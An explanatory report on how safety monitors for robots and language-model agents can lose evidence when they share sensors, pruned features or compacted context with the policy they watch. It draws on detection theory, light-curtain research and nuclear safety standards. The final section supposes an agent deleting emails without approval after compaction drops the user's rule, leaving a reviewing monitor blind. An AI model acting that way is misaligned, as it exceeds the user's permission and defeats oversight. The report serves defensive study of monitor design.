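Exploring forever at a fixed rate has a lasting cost. Veeravalli and colleagues calculate that it lengthens the delay by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ε), or 25 percent when ε is 0.2. Their own procedure explores less as the required time between false alarms grows:

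1. The monitor estimates which change best fits its last w readings. It ignores older readings, because a long stretch from before the change would bias the estimate.
2. It looks where that estimate predicts the largest divergence.
3. At up to q steps in each window of w, it looks at a random place instead.

The delay approaches the best possible if w and q both grow, q/w shrinks toward zero, and w grows more slowly than log G. So the share of exploratory looks can become very small, but their number has to keep growing.

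In simulations with ten data streams, three of which changed, even one random look per window was enough to beat a greedy algorithm. The greedy algorithm watches one stream until its score triggers an alarm or falls to zero, then moves to the next.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, built exploration into the choice of every look. Their method treats log(f₁/f₀) as a reward and picks the place with the highest value of

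average reward + √(4v log W / N)

where N is the number of looks at that place in the current interval, W is now the length of the interval, and v is a bound on how noisy the rewards are. The bonus is largest for places with few looks, so the monitor does not settle on one place too early. The method also discards its averages and starts again every W steps. Otherwise it would concentrate before the change on whichever place happened to have the highest average, and would then rarely check the others.

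One test had ten streams, of which two changed by 0.1 and one by 1. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, D is 0.005 for the small changes and 0.5 for the large one. By the delay formula with G = 10,000, a monitor watching only a weakly changed stream would need about 1,840 steps, compared with about 18 for the strongly changed one. The greedy algorithm tended to keep sampling the weakly changed streams. A fixed schedule that cycled through all ten did better because it regularly returned to the strongly changed stream, although it also sampled streams that had not changed. Huang and colleagues' method had the shortest delays and needed less computation per step than the 2023 procedure.

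All these methods assume that the monitor controls the sensor at every step. If only one step in twenty were reserved for the monitor, its delay would be roughly twenty times as long, unless it could request more steps once its readings began to suggest a problem.

### Random looks with a calculable chance of detection

A light curtain is a steerable depth sensor that detects objects only along a surface chosen by the user. A camera reads its image one column at a time, from left to right, while a moving mirror aims a sheet of laser light. The light crosses each column's line of view at a chosen distance, and an object there appears bright. Light curtains are much cheaper and have higher resolution than lidar, which measures depth across the whole scene. But a light curtain can't detect objects it doesn't touch, so safety depends on where the system places it.

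In *Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Ancha, Pathak and colleagues (2021) set out to estimate a robot's safety envelope, a surface that separates the robot from the nearest obstacle in every direction the sensor covers. They used random light curtains to find obstacles and a neural network to track them.

A random curtain can't place each column's point independently, because the mirror's speed and acceleration are limited. The researchers therefore represented the possible curtains as a graph. Each node holds the points for two neighbouring columns, which together determine the mirror's position and speed. An edge connects two nodes if the mirror can make the movement between them, so every path through the graph is a curtain the device can produce.

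The system generates a curtain column by column. For each column, it draws a random target distance and picks the reachable point closest to it. The probability of drawing a distance is proportional to that distance, because there is more ground to cover farther out. Picking uniformly among the reachable points would be simpler, but it can produce curtains that stay at nearly the same distance and leave much of the scene unchecked.

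The chance that a random curtain detects an object of a given size, shape and position can be calculated exactly by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by working through smaller ones:

1. A simulator determines, for every possible curtain point, whether the light returned by the object would exceed the detection threshold.
2. In the last column, each node gets a detection probability of 1 if its point would detect the object and 0 if not.
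3. Working backwards, each earlier node gets 1 if its own point would detect the object. Otherwise it gets the average of the next nodes' probabilities, weighted by how likely the curtain is to move to each.
4. The average over the starting nodes is the probability for the whole curtain.

For an object two metres square, this calculation took about 0.8 seconds. Estimating the same number by generating many random curtains was orders of magnitude slower and still left some error.

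If one curtain detects an object with probability P, then n independent curtains detect it with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Using the average dimensions of each type of object in KITTI, a driving dataset, Ancha and colleagues found that four random curtains give at least a 90 percent chance of detection for every type. Four curtains take about 67 milliseconds. Four curtains give a 90 percent chance when P is about 0.44, and eight would then give 99 percent. These figures assume objects of average size, and a smaller object, such as a child, would be harder to detect.

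Random curtains find obstacles well but follow them inefficiently, so the researchers trained a network to forecast where the envelope would be at the next time step. The network takes as input the positions and brightness readings of recent curtains, along with the output of a simple hand-written rule that moves the curtain closer after a detection and farther away otherwise. The system places the next curtain at the forecast position. It also continues to place random curtains, and wherever one detects an object, the object's position immediately replaces the forecast.

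In simulated city driving, the results were:

| Method | Average error (Huber loss) | Estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with random curtains | 0.057 | 74.2% |
| Hand-written rule with random curtains | 0.115 | 68.5% |
| Forecaster without random curtains | 0.122 | 67.5% |
| Random curtains only | 0.148 | 60.7% |

Without random curtains, the learned forecaster did slightly worse than the hand-written rule with them. In one scene with three pedestrians, the forecaster missed two, and the first two random curtains found one each. In a test with a real device and two people walking quickly in front of it, 85.8 percent of the full system's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, compared with 68.4 percent for the hand-written rule.

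This is good evidence for keeping some sensor measurements independent of a learned model. The detection probability comes from the curtains' known randomness and the sensor's physics, so it still holds when the forecaster is wrong.

### Choosing looks that predict a violation

The monitors described so far detect hazards that have already appeared. In *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Udupa and Fu (2026) trained a monitor to choose the observations that best predict whether a robot will break a safety rule in the next k steps.

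In the simulation, a robot carries a sensitive chemical through a pedestrian area with 45 locations. It has to visit the Space Lab before the Chemistry Lab and avoid two moving obstacles. The monitor doesn't control the robot or share its camera. At each of 30 steps, the monitor can query one of ten proximity sensors or none. A sensor reports whether the robot, an obstacle or both are nearby, but misses them 15 percent of the time.

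The monitor combines a hidden Markov model of the movements with a finite automaton that tracks the safety rule. The hidden state is the position of the robot and the nearby obstacle, and it changes with known probabilities. The monitor receives only a sensor reading that depends on this state and the query. The automaton is a simple machine with a few states. It records whether the robot has visited the Space Lab, and it moves permanently to a failure state if the robot collides with an obstacle or reaches the Chemistry Lab before the Space Lab.

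Combining the two gives a probability for each pair of position and rule status. The monitor updates these probabilities after each reading and projects them k steps ahead. The probability that lands in the failure state is the forecast risk, r. The uncertainty of the forecast is its entropy:

H = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

Entropy is 1 bit when the risk is 50 percent and 0.29 bits when it is 5 percent. Training minimises the average entropy plus a weight α times the query penalty. The penalty is 5 for staying with the same sensor, 10 for switching to another, and 0 for making no query. The query budget therefore limits the policy to one query per step and penalises each query, but does not cap the total.

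A network with memory chooses each query based on the past queries and answers. Its choices affect which readings arrive, but for a given set of readings, the forecast depends only on the model. Training can therefore penalize each run by its entropy and make the queries that led to low entropy more likely.

Udupa and Fu measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. The oracle in their comparison was always given the true state, but not the robot's future random moves.

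| Steps ahead (k) | Random queries | Learned queries | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The learned queries closed 69 to 75 percent of the gap between random queries and the oracle, while using 12 to 15 percent fewer sensing resources than random queries. When queries were penalized more heavily, the monitor still forecast better than with random queries and used about 73 percent fewer resources. This suggests that a monitor with a small share of sensor time can make up for it by choosing its queries well. However, the experiment did not include a fixed schedule or a simple hand-written rule, either of which might have closed part of the gap without training.

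### What reserved looks cost the task

A light curtain can check a new surface in about 17 milliseconds because only a small mirror has to move. Turning a whole camera takes much longer. If the monitor on the LEAP robot has to check a doorway 120 degrees to one side, the camera must pan 76.5 degrees to bring it into the frame. This takes about 1.5 seconds at top speed, and returning takes as long. The path straight ahead is out of view for about 1.3 of those 3 seconds, during which the robot can walk 1.9 metres.

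At ten steps per second, this look occupies the camera for about 30 steps, so a look every 20 steps is impossible. The monitor could keep the camera on the doorway for several frames to get more images from each turn, but consecutive images of the same view usually add less evidence than independent ones, and the path ahead would be out of view for longer. The robot could also stop during the look, which would keep it from moving over ground it can't see but would lose time.

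How much safety checks reduce task performance depends on how often the monitor uses the sensor and when. LEAP's scripted sweep, which succeeded much less often than learned gaze, is an extreme case because it used the camera all the time. The drones of Malczyk and colleagues covered much more space with almost no loss of success, but their policy could time the extra looks to suit the flight. A monitor could similarly wait until the path ahead is clear, provided there is a firm limit on how long the policy can delay it.

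### Blind spots of a learned monitor

Like a task policy, a learned monitoring policy can neglect places because it points sensors where a reading could improve its own objective. In Udupa and Fu's method, that objective is certainty about the forecast, as calculated from the model. If the model puts the risk at 0.1 percent, the entropy is only 0.011 bits. A reading can't reduce the entropy by more than that on average, so a small penalty on queries would be enough to rule the reading out. If the true risk is 10 percent, the monitor may never take the readings that would reveal the error.

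This could happen if developers retrained the robot's policy and the robot began to take a different route. The hidden Markov model would still contain the old movement probabilities, and the monitor would use them to choose its queries. In the simulated building, 11 of the 45 locations have no sensor, including the Space Lab. The monitor has to infer visits there from readings taken elsewhere, and that inference also depends on the movement model.

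Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm a violation would do. A 5 percent risk of scratching a wall and a 5 percent risk of hitting a person have the same entropy, so a monitor that checks for both would need an objective that weights them differently.

Some random looks would protect against these errors, as they did with light curtains, but a monitor that divides a small reserve among many places can check each one only rarely. Suppose a monitor has 5 percent of the camera's steps, uses a fifth of those for random looks and divides these looks evenly among ten places. Each place then gets a random look once in a thousand steps on average, so at ten steps per second, a hazard that one image can reveal would go unseen for an average of 100 seconds. With D = 0.5 and G = 10,000, random looks alone would take about 18,400 steps, or half an hour, to detect a change that the learned policy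 had overlooked.

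## Monitors that share the policy's sensors or internal features

Reserved looks divide one camera's time between the policy and the monitor. Engineers can instead give the monitor a sensor of its own, which the policy cannot aim. At the other extreme, a monitor may receive no sensor data at all, only numbers that the policy's neural network has computed from the image. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort monitors that sit outside a learned model by whether they read its input, its internal representation or its output. When the policy also controls the sensors, the more of its choices come between the world and the monitor, the more ways there are to lose evidence:

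| What the monitor reads | Can turning the policy's camera remove evidence? | Can cropping or pruning the image? | Can a change in what the network computes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensor | No, but moving the robot's body can | No | No |
| The policy's raw camera stream | Yes | No | No |
| Features the policy has computed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monitor with a separate sensor may still have an incomplete view. If the robot carries the sensor, the view changes whenever the robot walks or turns. A wall-mounted camera avoids this, but the robot can still block its view of the hazard. *OLED* (2026) describes an independent monitor that evaluates a robot using external colour cameras and a description of the task, without access to the policy's internal features or planned actions.

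Extra views can matter more to a monitor as the policy improves. In simulations described in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a better policy failed less often, but a camera-based monitor missed a larger share of the remaining failures because they occurred in different states from the earlier ones. Adding another view to check for failures helped.

### A healthy camera pointed the wrong way

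NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* reads the same camera streams as the perception software it protects. During installation, it records how each camera's healthy images look, including their brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour. It then compares live images with that reference and marks a camera as invalid if a problem persists. It can detect a covered or fogged lens, lost focus, bad exposure and a lost or corrupted stream. At startup, it treats every camera as untrusted until it has received a sustained run of healthy frames, which is a sensible default when there is no evidence yet that the camera works.

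SAIM's list of faults does not include pointing direction. If a camera pans from a doorway to an equally well-lit stretch of corridor, the new images are just as sharp and detailed. Their statistics can therefore stay within the normal range, and SAIM would keep reporting a valid sensor. A turn toward a blank wall might trigger an alarm, but only because the wall looks unusual.

NVIDIA tells users to repeat the learning step whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes, which suits fixed cameras. For a steered camera, the reference would have to cover every direction the camera normally faces. The monitor would then accept a normal-looking image from any of those directions, including ones where the doorway is out of view.

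A monitor could use the camera's angle to check whether a doorway is in view, which would take less computation than analysing the image. With LEAP's 87-degree field of view, a doorway 60 degrees to the right is in the frame only when the camera points between 16.5 and 103.5 degrees to the right. A few lines of code could report the doorway as unobserved at any other angle. This check would not detect a fogged lens, so a monitor that shares the policy's camera stream also needs to analyse the image.

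### How a policy discards parts of an image

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its vision encoder splits each image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. Later layers combine the tokens by attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes for each input.

Attention alone doesn't delete any tokens, since each one keeps some weight. A monitor that reads all the tokens can still use the ones the policy largely ignored. But if a patch showing a person's hand has a weight of 0.001, it adds very little to the weighted average, and a monitor that reads only that average will have difficulty recovering the patch's information.

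Visual-token pruning deletes tokens to save processing time. *When and What to Prune?* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes SAPrune, which scores each token by the average attention it receives from the parts of the network that produce the action. It removes tokens at three layers, chosen because attention has settled by then, and keeps 32 of the original 256. On a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, this cut one model's processing time from 104 to 60 milliseconds, while its success rate fell only from 95.4 to 94.5 percent.

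Shi and colleagues found that keeping only the most-attended tokens tends to drop nearby objects and background cues that the robot needs. SAPrune therefore also keeps some tokens that respond differently to the action and the instruction. But it draws these from a pool already ranked by attention from the action, so a bystander's hand that is irrelevant to the grasp may never enter the pool.

*ActPrune* (2026) moves the choice of image patches ahead of the vision encoder. It uses the policy's previous predicted action to estimate where the gripper is heading. In the fixed camera's view, it keeps the patches along that path and some anchor patches chosen for their meaning. In the wrist camera's view, it drops patches that have not changed after correcting for the camera's own movement. The method made models up to 1.61 times faster with a negligible loss of success. It also makes an ordinary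 arm movement a sensing action, because the movement determines which parts of the next image the network processes, even from the fixed camera.

Pruning tokens can improve a policy's task success as well as its speed. In *DTP* (2026), removing tokens that distracted a policy from its task raised one model's average success from 68.7 to 74.0 percent. A developer who looks only at task success would have good reason to adopt such a method, whatever it removes.

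Driving models show how much an average score can hide. In *ST-Prune*, Sha, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied several pruning methods to a model that reads images from multiple cameras, keeping a quarter of the tokens. One benchmark, DriveLM, is a set of questions about driving scenes. On a second, NuInstruct, mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the model finds and locates objects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

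| Pruning method | DriveLM average | Object location (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 22.3 |
| VisPruner | 57.1 | 1.9 |
| DivPrune | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| PACT | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| ST-Prune | 58.8 | 24.3 |

The three general-purpose methods lowered scores by about two points on DriveLM and removed almost all ability to locate objects on NuInstruct. ST-Prune, which favours moving objects, recent frames and content that only one camera covers, caused no loss there. In one scene, a vehicle approaching from behind appeared only in the rear right camera. With VisPruner or DivPrune, the model answered that there was no risk to the car. DivPrune had kept some tokens near the vehicle, so a model can miss a hazard even when pruning has removed only part of the evidence.

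Methods that choose varied tokens can also discard needed ones. *Prune2Drive* (2025) reports that its method can leave too few tokens on large objects of uniform colour, because their patches look alike. Its examples are an orange bus and three white vehicles.

### Why a failure detector inherits the loss

A model's own confidence may not warn a monitor that visual input is missing. In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked general vision-language models whether a given object was in a picture. When pruning removed every token of an object that was present, one model's accuracy fell from 59 to 17 percent, but its average confidence barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.82. The pruned tokens leave no placeholder, so the network's input contains no sign that anything is missing.

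Restoring a few tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested this on FastV, a method that keeps the most-attended tokens, by replacing up to eight of the 64 kept tokens with ones that covered the object. Accuracy on the affected questions rose from 5 to 65 percent, whereas swapping in tokens from elsewhere made little difference. With 64 tokens, FastV removed the object completely in 31 percent of questions, compared with 1.3 percent for a method that chose varied tokens relevant to the question. The study did not include robots, but the mechanism does not depend on what the network's output is used for.

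Several recent failure detectors for robots read the policy's internal features. *SAFE* (2025) trains one on runs labelled as successes or failures. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built one that needs no examples of failure. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the detector passes the policy's training data through the network and records the features just before the final layer. For each position in the planned sequence of actions, it stores their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they normally vary together.
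2. During a run, it computes d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) for the current features f at each position, and takes the largest value. A high value means the features are unlike those from training.
3. The policy replans before it has carried out its whole plan, so consecutive plans overlap. The detector measures how far they disagree about the gripper's position, relative to its speed, and smooths the result over time.
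4. It raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

The team tested the detector with two policies on six physical tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy and task. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm. The combined detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 for one policy and between 0.63 and 0.96 for the other. It added only 1.3 to 2.2 percent to the time needed to compute an action, which is a strong practical reason to reuse features.

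Suppose the policy prunes every token that shows a hand at the edge of the table before any other token has absorbed information about the hand. The features f are then the same whether or not the hand is there, and so are d² and the planned actions. Neither score can reveal the hand at any threshold. Seligmann and colleagues did not test pruned policies, but this follows from their detector's inputs. They do acknowledge that it can miss failures in which features and actions both look consistent, such as a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction.

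The loss is smaller if pruning happens later, because other tokens may already have picked up some information about the hand. With SAPrune, a monitor could also read the encoder's full output before pruning, without processing the image again. ActPrune produces no such output for the discarded patches, so the monitor would have to go back to the raw image.

Policy features can also contain evidence that the policy fails to use. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots stay farther from a child than from a trash bin. The policies could distinguish obstacles that call for more caution from those that call for less, but they did not consistently adjust their movements accordingly.

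*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a similar gap in a driving model. The model's visual features encoded a hazard, but its planned path still ran into it. At a distance of 8 metres, most of its plans did brake, but too late. A monitor that reads those features could have caught this failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that such monitors can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene, but developers have to refit them for each policy.

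The reliability of these signals has varied in tests on real and simulated robots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, with one false alarm in eight successful runs. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six on the second cup but none of the four on the first, where the robot stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned about.

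Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of a simulated robot's view with a black rectangle, which cut task success from 57 to 17 percent. A simple classifier of the policy's features ranked steps just before a failure above earlier steps 97 percent of the time. When the researchers instead shifted the image sideways, without retraining the classifier, the figure fell to 69 percent. Both scores may be too high, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. With its alarm threshold set on normal runs, the classifier gave an average of 3.3 warnings per normal run. The black rectangle is also an obvious artefact, whereas a camera facing elsewhere produces an ordinary image.

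Monitors that read a policy's output can depend on perception in the same way. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to judge whether a car's planned path is safe. If the car's perception has missed another vehicle, the network needs a separate perception monitor to estimate that vehicle's position and speed. With these estimates, the network reached 90 percent accuracy. The perception monitor cannot supply them if it shares a camera that never covered the vehicle.

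### How older safety rules treat shared sensors

Engineers of nuclear plants and other hazardous machinery met this problem long before learned policies. In a pressurised-water reactor, a control system adjusts the flow of water into a steam generator to keep the level steady, and a protection system shuts the reactor down if the level gets too low. Suppose both systems read one level transmitter, the normal level is 50 percent and the shutdown limit is 20 percent. The transmitter then sticks at 70 percent:

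1. The control system reduces the flow, because the level appears too high.
2. The real level falls from 50 percent toward 20 percent.
3. At 20 percent, the protection system should shut the reactor down, but its input is still 70 percent, so it does nothing.

One fault has both created the danger and disabled the alarm. Extra transmitters help, but three may not be enough. If a shutdown requires low readings from two of the three, the two good transmitters can still trigger it, but if one of them has also failed, the last cannot trigger it alone. IEEE 279, an older standard for nuclear protection systems, requires the remaining channels to work even after a second random failure. Four transmitters would meet that requirement under the same two-vote rule.

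US nuclear regulations do not ban sensors shared by a reactor's control and protection systems. General Design Criterion 24, in Appendix A to the eCFR's *Part 50—Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, sets conditions on sharing. If any single control component or channel fails, or any single shared protection component or channel fails or is removed from service, what remains must still meet all the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The criterion also limits connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

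IEEE 603, the successor to IEEE 279, addresses the steam generator case more directly. If a single credible event can make a non-safety system create a dangerous condition and also block the main protection against it, the designer must provide either alternative channels that the event does not affect or separate equipment that detects the event and limits the consequences. The alternative channels can differ from the main protection in what they measure, the equipment they use, or both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made editions of both standards binding, and which one applies depends partly on when the plant got its licence.

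These rules carry over to a robot with one steerable camera. When the policy pans the camera away from the path ahead, the robot may walk into a person without triggering the collision monitor. IEEE 603 refers to a credible event, which a camera turn certainly is, whereas a rule about broken components might not apply because nothing has failed. Criterion 24 suggests a simple design test, which is to assume the shared camera is out of service and check whether the monitor can still protect the person.

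Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, an ordinary controller whose failures can trigger the safety system can be treated as non-safety equipment only if the two are independent. Otherwise, the designer must develop the controller to safety standards, which would be very hard for a large neural network. A monitor that depends on the policy's camera commands would not obviously be independent of the policy.

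The standard also describes a way to estimate β, the share of failures that affect two channels at once. Suppose the policy and the monitor each miss a hazard 1 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause (β = 0.1), both miss it about 0.11 percent of the time. If every miss happens because their shared camera is pointed elsewhere, β is 1 and both miss it 1 percent of the time, so the monitor catches none of the hazards the policy misses.

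ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, lets designers split a strict safety requirement between two less strictly developed parts, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Designers must therefore look for failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one part to the other. If the parts are not independent enough, both must meet the original requirement. Building a shared camera to the stricter grade would make it less likely to break but would not stop the policy from turning it away. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a working camera that turns away on command is not malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately.

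### Taking the camera away from the policy

Designers could separate the monitor from the policy without adding a second camera by taking control of the existing one away from the policy. *PAC-MAN* proposed this in July 2026 for its ball-dodging humanoid, which has about 0.6 seconds to react. A throw counts as a success only if the ball doesn't touch the robot and the robot stays upright.

The researchers trained policies with different amounts of safety guidance, based on control barrier functions. Let h be the gap between the ball and a part of the body. The barrier condition is

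rate of change of h + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The gap may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Link-CBF subtracts reward when any body part violates this condition. Joint-CBF calculates a correction to the robot's joint movements that would satisfy a similar condition, and subtracts more reward the larger the correction. A runtime filter can also apply the correction while the robot moves, but it needs the ball's true position, which is available only in simulation.

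Each policy then used either a fixed head camera or one that could tilt up and down by 30 degrees. The simulator aimed the tilting camera perfectly at the ball. When the robot had to walk back to its place between throws, the success rates were:

| Safety guidance | Fixed camera | Aimed camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% |
| Link-CBF | 89% | 94% |
| Joint-CBF | 76% | 90% |
| Joint-CBF with runtime filter | 90% | 95% |

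Aiming the camera added 5 or 6 points in three of the cases and 14 points for Joint-CBF alone. With the fixed camera, the more elaborate guidance did worse than no guidance. The researchers suspect that Joint-CBF requires the policy to respect a barrier it cannot perceive accurately. If so, stronger safety training is worthwhile only when the sensors give the policy enough information to use it.

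Perfect aim is an upper limit, because no real robot knows exactly where the ball is. On a physical robot, *PAC-MAN* proposes using the tracker that already finds the ball in the colour image to control the camera's tilting joint, instead of letting the policy aim the camera. The policy could then no longer turn the camera away from the ball, although it could still move the head by crouching or leaning. The team left this for future work because it needs extra hardware. Their physical robot, which had a fixed camera, dodged 19 of 20 throws.

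For a safety monitor, it would be better to have a tracker aim the camera than the policy, as long as the tracker follows the right object. A person selects the ball by clicking on it, so the camera would follow that ball and not a second one or a child who walks in from the side. When the tracker loses the ball, the present system gives the policy an image in which everything is far away, the same as when there is no ball. This prevents needless dodging, but a monitor would need a separate signal that tracking had failed.

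### What separate sensors cost

One fixed, forward-facing camera would cover the path ahead and add little weight. Covering every horizontal direction would take five cameras like LEAP's, since four 87-degree views leave gaps totaling 12 degrees. The robot would have to carry and power all five, and the monitor would have to process five images every cycle. On a small drone, the extra weight could shorten flights too much for five cameras to be practical.

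Nuclear regulators accept that full separation is not always worth the money. NRC guidance says that the risks from most research reactors and other facilities that do not generate power can be acceptably small even if the protection system is not separated from other systems. A document on the NRC's website says that independent and diverse control systems also increase complexity and maintenance costs, and divert resources from activities that matter more for safety. The same reasoning applies to robots. A slow, light robot vacuum hardly needs a second camera to protect people, but a fast humanoid in a crowded corridor probably does.

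Separate sensors can also disagree without either being broken. If two cameras take their images a tenth of a second apart on a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second, the robot moves 15 centimetres between them. The designer then has to decide what counts as an alarm. Suppose each sensor misses 5 percent of hazards, gives a false alarm in 1 percent of safe cases, and makes its errors independently:

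| Alarm rule | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 2% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Voting among three sensors lowers both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which helps explain its appeal in nuclear plants. With steerable cameras, the voting rule must also account for a camera that does not cover the hazard. If one of three cameras faces elsewhere and the system counts this as a vote for "clear", both of the others must detect the hazard, and the miss rate rises to 9.75 percent. If that camera abstains and either of the others can raise the alarm, the miss rate is 0.25 percent, but false alarms occur in about 2 percent of safe cases.

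## Language-model agents that edit their own context

A monitor's evidence about a language-model agent depends on which record of the session the monitor reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through a crowded mailbox, suggest deletions and wait for approval before deleting anything. The software around the agent keeps a full log of its inputs, tool calls and results. The model works from the active context, which is the text it receives at its next step. The mailbox is the actual state of the environment, whatever the log or the context contains.

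The log and the active context are nearly the same at first. They diverge when the context fills up and the software replaces earlier parts of it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction.

| Information | Full log | Active context after compaction | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule to wait for approval | Yes | Only if the summary includes it | No |
| An email the agent read early on | Yes | Only if the summary includes it | Yes, unless someone deleted it |
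| A deletion the agent has just made | Yes, as a tool call | Yes, as a tool call | Yes, as a missing email |
| An email the agent never opened | No | No | Yes |

A safety check could read any of the three. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a separate model reviews each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several of its plans started in this mode from August 2026. A check of this kind can enforce "wait for my approval" only if its input contains that message. If it read only an active context that had lost the rule, it could not tell that a deletion violated it.

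### What happens in one compaction step

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, each a word or part of a word. In the setup that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested, a compaction step runs as follows:

1. The software counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction at a threshold, such as 100,000 tokens for a model that can read 128,000.
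2. It sends the history to a language model, the summariser, with a request for a summary.
3. The summariser writes one. In the tests, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens on average, less than 1 percent of the original length.
4. The software replaces the history with the summary, adds the next message and passes both to the agent.

The wording of the request affects what the summary keeps. By default, Anthropic prompts the model for anything that would help continue the task, such as the current state and next steps. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses a prompt with fixed headings, including one for the user's constraints and preferences. Claude Code users can also specify what a summary should focus on. If they don't, the summary keeps what the automatic pass "guesses is important," according to Anthropic's *context window* page.

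By the data-processing inequality, a monitor that reads only the summary can never detect more than an ideal monitor of the full log. A test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives one example of how much a summary can lose. A Claude model had 2,000 facts about drugs in its context, and compaction then shortened the context about 37-fold. When asked about 20 randomly chosen facts, the model answered 40 percent correctly and reported that the other 60 percent were gone.

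In that test the model at least detected the loss. *SELD* (2026) addresses losses of evidence that checking the final answer doesn't reveal, because a model can often answer correctly without the evidence. The method compares the model's preferences among the answers it did not give, since those preferences shift when the evidence disappears.

### Agents that choose what to keep

The coding tools Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode by default start compaction at a token threshold and follow a fixed recipe (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026, *CTXAgent*). The same model may act as both agent and summariser, but the tools' designers chose when compaction happens, so the resulting gaps in the active context don't come from the policy's own sensing actions.

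Other systems leave the choice to the agent. VISTA, by Xu and colleagues, lets an agent archive blocks of context or permanently delete them, and gives it a dashboard showing each block's size and age and the remaining space. To archive blocks, the agent writes a short summary to replace them. The software then moves the exact text to a file and leaves a reference to it in the context, so the agent can later read back all or part of the original.

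Xu and colleagues prove a limit on what an agent can do without an archive. Suppose the history consists of N independent blocks of k random bits, the context has room for only B bits, and the agent learns which block it must reproduce only after compressing the history. Then

chance of reproducing the block exactly ≤ B/(Nk) + 1/k

With 100 blocks of 100 bits and room for 1,000 bits, the chance of recovering a block that is needed later is at most 11 percent. An agent with an archive can always recover it if the references and one restored block fit in its context. The 11 percent limit would also apply to any monitor, however capable, that had only the compressed context and later needed one of the blocks.

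VISTA works without training, but Xu and colleagues also describe a way to train the agent. The reward is the agent's task score, between 0 and 1, minus penalties for an overfull context, invalid context commands, and archiving something only to restore it immediately. The penalty for fullness rises from 0 when the context is 80 percent full to 1 when it is completely full. Archiving and deleting both avoid this penalty, but archiving leaves a reference that takes up a little space. The reward therefore favours archiving over deletion only if the task might need the text again.

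CTXAgent, by Busch and colleagues, uses one paragraph of instructions and no training or reward. The paragraph tells the agent to compact its context when it finishes a substantial piece of work, and to preserve the user's facts and standing instructions. The agent writes the summary and chooses how much recent text to keep word for word. The software archives the rest with an index so that the agent can recall old tool results. A second tool lets the agent replace individual tool results with one-line notes.

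Given identical instructions in long sessions of mixed coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 compacted its context three or four times per session, GPT-6.1 Sol did so about eight times, and Claude Haiku 5.5 never did. A monitor that read only the active context would therefore receive different evidence depending on which model ran the agent.

In *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026), the agent rewrites its memory at every step. Each prompt contains the original task, the agent's latest memory and the newest observation. The agent returns an updated memory and an action, and the software then drops the old observation from the prompt. The software supplies the original task afresh each time, so the agent can't rewrite it, and any rule in it is always present. A rule that the agent reads later, perhaps in a file, remains only if the agent keeps copying it into memory.

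Without training, agents were usually less successful with the rewritten memory than with their full history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.4 percent with its full history and 40.4 percent with the rewritten memory. Kimi K3 instead improved slightly, from 62.9 to 64.0 percent.

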